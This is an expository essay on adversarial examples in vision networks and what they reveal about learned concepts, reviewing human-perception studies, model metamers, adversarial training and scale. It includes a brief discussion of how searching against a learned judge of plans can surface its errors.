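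A large enough change to an image can change its correct label. The panda is still a panda after a change of 0.007 per pixel value, but at the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images that no longer clearly showed their original class. The argument is therefore safest for very small changes, or for tasks where a program can compute the label of the perturbed input, such as Kindermans and Staats's curves.

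The premise about abundant data holds only for natural data. Kindermans and Staats's network remained fragile after training on millions of correctly labelled curves, but it became much more robust when they added noise to the training images. So the same network could learn a rule much closer to the intended one if it also had labels for unnatural inputs.

The conclusion follows even without this premise, because two rules that label the same input differently are different rules. But the premise excludes a less interesting explanation, that the network only needs more examples of the same kind.

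However, a network may use a different rule from people and still have the same concept, just as someone who misreads a word in poor light still knows the word. Before concluding that a network lacks a concept, we need to know whether people make similar errors, and whether the network's errors come from its representation of the concept or from how it uses that representation.

### Small changes that influence people

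If small perturbations also fooled people, who have the concept of a cat, then being fooled by them would not be enough to show that a network lacks that concept. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people. They gave ten networks an extra layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that pushed all ten towards assigning an image to another class. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

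Participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbation upside down, so that it was equally strong but no longer lined up with the image. The upright perturbations fooled networks outside the original ten 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

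People also made more errors with the upright perturbations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment with the same design and number of participants. In a separate test, Elsayed and colleagues gave participants only wrong answers to choose from. For example, they perturbed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. Participants chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the images harder to see.

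People with unlimited time generally still recognised the original class, and Elsayed and colleagues used these unhurried judgements as the standard of correctness. A standard like this is needed because people could never be wrong if the correct label were whatever they answered at the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used perturbations of only 2 to 16 steps. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants compared two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, for example, they might see two versions of an omelette picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants' choices depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they were not just choosing the less distorted image.

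In this experiment, people's choices matched the perturbation 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With a perturbation of 2 steps, they matched it 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations matched them 85.3% of the time.

These choices are preferences between nearly identical images, not misclassifications. When participants had to name the object in a single image, they made few errors even at 16 steps. People seem to be sensitive to some of the patterns that fool networks but give them very little weight. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared sensitivity to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that the patterns carry real information about the class.

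Other evidence of agreement between people and networks is weaker. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a network had given to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement fell to near chance with controls for the choice of images and answer options. It concluded that participants had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The paired images are less open to this objection because both images in a pair show the same object.

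Comparisons with people are also uneven, because an attacker can compute a network's gradients but not a brain's. These studies therefore used only perturbations computed from networks. People may be vulnerable to other perturbations that nobody knows how to construct.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to make much more effective perturbations. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The largest perturbations had an L2 size of 30, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 steps. Random changes of this size do not affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

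With these perturbations, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same budget.

The participants may not have been wrong. If most people see a different animal, perhaps the image now shows one, and the premise that the correct label stays the same is false. The experiment does show that images of different animals can be much closer together than random changes would suggest. However, the perturbation had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as it affected a separately trained robust network.

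### Images that a network cannot tell apart

A network might represent the intended concept well in its inner layers and go wrong only in the readout, the step that turns this representation into a label. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives a possible example from language models. Large models' answers matched human judgements of word similarity better than small models' answers did, but the match between internal representations and human judgements did not depend on size in the same way. Small models may therefore encode more knowledge than their answers show.

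The readout does not seem to be the only cause of adversarial errors in image networks. Gorton and Lewis found that attacked images activated nearly three times as many features as clean ones in the last stage of a ResNet18, whereas a fault in the readout alone should leave the inner representation mostly intact. A more direct test is to look for images that the network represents in the same way but that people see as completely different.

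Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call such images model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They start with white noise and use gradient descent to change it until the activations at one stage of the network match those for a natural image. They accept the result only if the network gives it the same label as the natural image and the activations match far more closely than those of random pairs of natural images. People then choose which of 16 categories the object in the metamer belongs to.

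If two images have identical activations at some stage, no readout from that stage can tell them apart. The metamers' activations match those of the original images only approximately, with correlations close to 1, so a very sensitive readout might still find a difference. But the metamers at least show that the activations no longer clearly separate a picture of a cat from an image in which nobody sees a cat.

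Feather and colleagues tested ten image networks, including five trained on more data than the standard ImageNet set. People recognised metamers from early stages, which resembled the original images. Many metamers from the latest stages looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell to near chance. Networks that recognised spoken words gave similar results, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

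At late stages, networks trained without labels produced metamers as unrecognisable as those from networks trained with labels, so labels are not the cause. Training on repainted images, which makes networks rely less on texture, didn't make the metamers more recognisable either.

Like the images in Salvatore and colleagues' accepted sets, metamers start from noise. But a metamer has to match every activation at a stage, while an accepted image has to reach only one probability. Metamers are therefore harder to dismiss as a result of forcing a network to put noise into one of its classes.

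Adversarial training made metamers much easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of the same network were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers.

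This is possible because adversarial examples reveal excessive sensitivity, whereas metamers reveal excessive invariance, and fixing one fault does not guarantee fixing the other.

Much of what makes metamers unrecognisable seems specific to each network. Other networks usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-stage metamers, and those they did recognise tended to be recognisable to people too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made to match several networks at once can be recognisable, even at late layers. The representations that networks share may therefore be closer to human concepts than those of any single network.

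Each person might have metamers that would look like noise to everyone else. Nobody can test this directly, because it would require access to the activity of a person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced these peculiarities in networks, so recognition doesn't require them. They also note that passing the metamer test would prove little by itself. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for an image would be the image itself.

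### Features that look meaningful

The effect of adversarial training on metamers fits earlier findings about robust networks. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) found that these networks' representations are approximately invertible, so an image reconstructed from a representation resembles the original. Researchers could also see and alter an image's features directly. Davis points to a similar effect in Mądry and colleagues' work with handwritten digits. A strong enough attack on the adversarially trained network changes the digits in ways people understand, for example by erasing enough of a 9's loop to make it look like a 4 or a 7.

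These results suggest that robust networks rely more on features that people can see. But adversarial training partly guarantees this, because it trains the network not to change its answer in response to any small change. Only a larger change can then alter the answer, and the most efficient large changes tend to add or remove visible parts of an object. A network could also respond to the same visible parts as people but combine them into a different rule.

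In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with digits, networks trained against large perturbations kept the original label even after the digit had visibly become another one. Features that look meaningful are therefore evidence about what a network uses, but they do not show that it uses them as people do.

### Rare inputs and heavy search

Adversarial examples hardly ever occur by chance, so they can reasonably be ignored when a classifier sorts ordinary photographs and has no attacker. Their rarity is a weaker reason to ignore them when the question is what the network has learned. If a pupil has memorised every sum in a textbook, only sums from outside the book show whether the pupil can add. The same reasoning applies to unfamiliar images that have a clear correct label, which most noise lacks.

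Rare inputs also stop being rare when something searches for them. In Go, the adversary used legal moves to reach positions that KataGo misjudged. Davis applies this point to a future AI system that uses a learned function to judge whether an action is good. The function may be right about almost all ordinary actions, but it becomes unsafe when the system uses it to search through an enormous number of unusual ones.

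Suppose a judge scores plans from 0 to 10 and is right except that it gives a 10 to one worthless plan in a million. Only one plan in a billion deserves a 10. A test on 1,000 random plans would almost certainly find no errors. But a search through a billion plans for those scored 10 would find about 1,000 worthless plans and one good one, even though the judge is 99.9999% accurate on random plans. A search that follows gradients, as PGD does, can reach such errors after examining far fewer than a billion plans.

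Adversarial training, the obvious remedy, is harder to apply to plans than to images. A slightly perturbed photograph can keep the original's label, but an unusual plan has no nearby original with a known label. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the trainer would also have to specify in advance what the search may try. Having people label the plans would be slow and expensive, and they may be fooled by adversarial examples of their own.

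Davis recounts a 2018 disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, about whether adversarial errors can be removed. Yudkowsky predicted that learned functions would keep "squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power would not remove them. Christiano thought it more likely that adversarial training would work with a large enough model and enough data. Davis regards Gaziv and colleagues' results as a clue in favour of Christiano's view.

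Later results on images partly support Christiano. Larger networks, more data and better training have greatly raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But most of the remaining errors are on images that people can still recognise. The tests also allow only small changes to existing photographs, so they provide little evidence about how networks would perform under an unrestricted search. KataGo kept losing to adversarial opponents after repeated retraining, which suggests that networks may remain vulnerable to such a search.

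Another commenter doubts that many categories of practical interest have smooth boundaries. A tiny change to a business plan might decide whether the business succeeds, so a classifier that always gives similar plans the same answer would be inaccurate. The commenter compares this to Newton's method, which solves equations but can reach completely different solutions from almost identical starting points. If most real categories lack smooth boundaries, a network's failure to learn a smooth boundary such as a sphere matters less.

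Others reply that a category can be irregular and still have a correct answer for each case. A network's errors may not match the category's real irregularities, so a search could still find bad plans that the network rates highly. Irregularity gives us less reason to expect stable answers, but it does not make errors harmless. The commenter who raised the point agrees that errors matter when someone deliberately selects the inputs.

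The risk of strange failures also depends on how hard the system searches for high-scoring examples. Image generators usually produce typical examples of what they have learned, and another commenter argues that this gives little reason to expect strange failures. But if a user asks for an example with a score so high that fewer than one in $10^{100}$ possibilities reach it, a million training examples will almost certainly include none. The generator's answer then depends on how it extrapolates, as an image classifier's answers do away from natural photographs.

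### Larger models and human concepts

These problems might shrink with scale if larger models come to share human concepts. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* expects different kinds of vision system to become more alike as they grow, and cites the very large transformer with a shape bias of 87%. When another commenter asked whether size or other changes had caused that bias, the first replied that researchers had predicted the effect of size well before anyone tested it. The first commenter accepts that adversarial examples still exist but expects them to look less strange.

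*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a general version of this idea, the Platonic hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they grow. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports some support for it, finding that better-performing vision models had representations more similar both to each other and to activity in the human visual cortex.

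Other comparisons find a weaker or less consistent effect of scale:

- *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study of more than 75 vision models in which training data and objectives strongly predicted similarity to people, while size and architecture had little effect.
- *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared 55 language models with a vision model. Recent language models did not continue the earlier trend towards greater similarity, though the vision model stayed the same throughout.
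- *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models were closer to human brain activity for most aspects of meaning, but not for emotion or causality.

Training models directly on human judgements can bring them closer to those judgements even when increasing their size does not. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine models before and after such training, and the share of human similarity choices that they predicted rose from 48% to 58%. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports about 57% for models of three sizes trained in this way, the largest with more than seven times as many parameters as the smallest. The larger models started closer to human judgements but did not end up closer. The training used about 2% of the available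 judgements, so more data might improve the match.

Nearly all this evidence concerns natural inputs, and people who argue from adversarial examples already assume that models and humans mostly agree on those. Anyone who appeals to scale in reply needs evidence that larger or more human-like models also respond to perturbations more as humans do.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether vision models that are more similar to people are also more robust to adversarial attacks. They evaluated 118 models on 106 benchmarks, which compared the models with brain activity and human behaviour or measured their performance on altered images. Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only at the smallest perturbation budget tested. Benchmarks that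 measure reliance on shape or texture predicted robustness much better, so some kinds of similarity to people may matter far more than others.

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks and measured the size and location of the perturbations. Accuracy correlated with the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network (0.70). But the perturbations that fooled more accurate networks were less concentrated on the parts of the image that people use to recognise the object, such as an animal's face (a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and agreement with people).

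The increase in robustness may be smaller than it looks, because Linsley and colleagues used a PGD attack with only three steps. They also measured the total L2 change at each network's own input size. The most accurate network takes images 336 pixels wide instead of the common 224, so the same change per pixel produces a total 1.5 times as large.

They also trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked as important. Attacks on these networks needed larger perturbations and more often targeted those parts, such as a monkey's face. Their ResNet-50 was less robust than an adversarially trained one but 14% more accurate. Information about how people recognise objects therefore seems to improve the learned rule in a way that scale alone did not.

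### A misplaced boundary, alien features or a missing concept

Adversarial errors can support three conclusions about a network, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest conclusion about a learned concept is that its boundary is in the wrong place. Showing this only requires inputs with a clear correct label that the network gets wrong after a small change. Researchers have found such inputs for almost every ordinary image classifier, and for the curves, a program confirms the labels. The conclusion holds even though people are slightly sensitive to the same perturbations, and it holds whether the fault is in the representation or the readout.

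A network's features are alien if it relies on them for natural inputs and people don't use them. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment supports the first condition, since networks that learned faint patterns could classify clean photographs. The second is only partly true, because Veerabadran and colleagues found that some faint patterns influence people too. Metamers are better evidence of alien representations, particularly when other networks don't recognise them either. There is therefore good evidence that many networks have some alien features, though the extent varies with how they were trained.

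An adversarial example cannot show that a network lacks a concept altogether, because that claim requires evidence that nothing in the network tracks the concept, even approximately. To support it, researchers would have to train new readouts at several stages and check that none recovers the concept, including on natural inputs where the usual cues are absent. They would also have to test whether a little further training repairs the errors, since a quick and general repair would suggest that the network already had most of what was needed.

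A cleaner way to find a missing concept is to separate cues that normally occur together. When Shah and colleagues combined a digit and a vehicle in each image, their networks ignored the vehicle, so they didn't use the difference between a car and a truck, even though it was consistent with every training label. Cues are much harder to separate in photographs, and ordinary classifiers recognise so many new examples that they probably don't lack the concept entirely. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups is a stronger candidate for a missing concept, because it persisted through repeated training on such positions, but an incomplete concept of a living group would explain the losses equally well.
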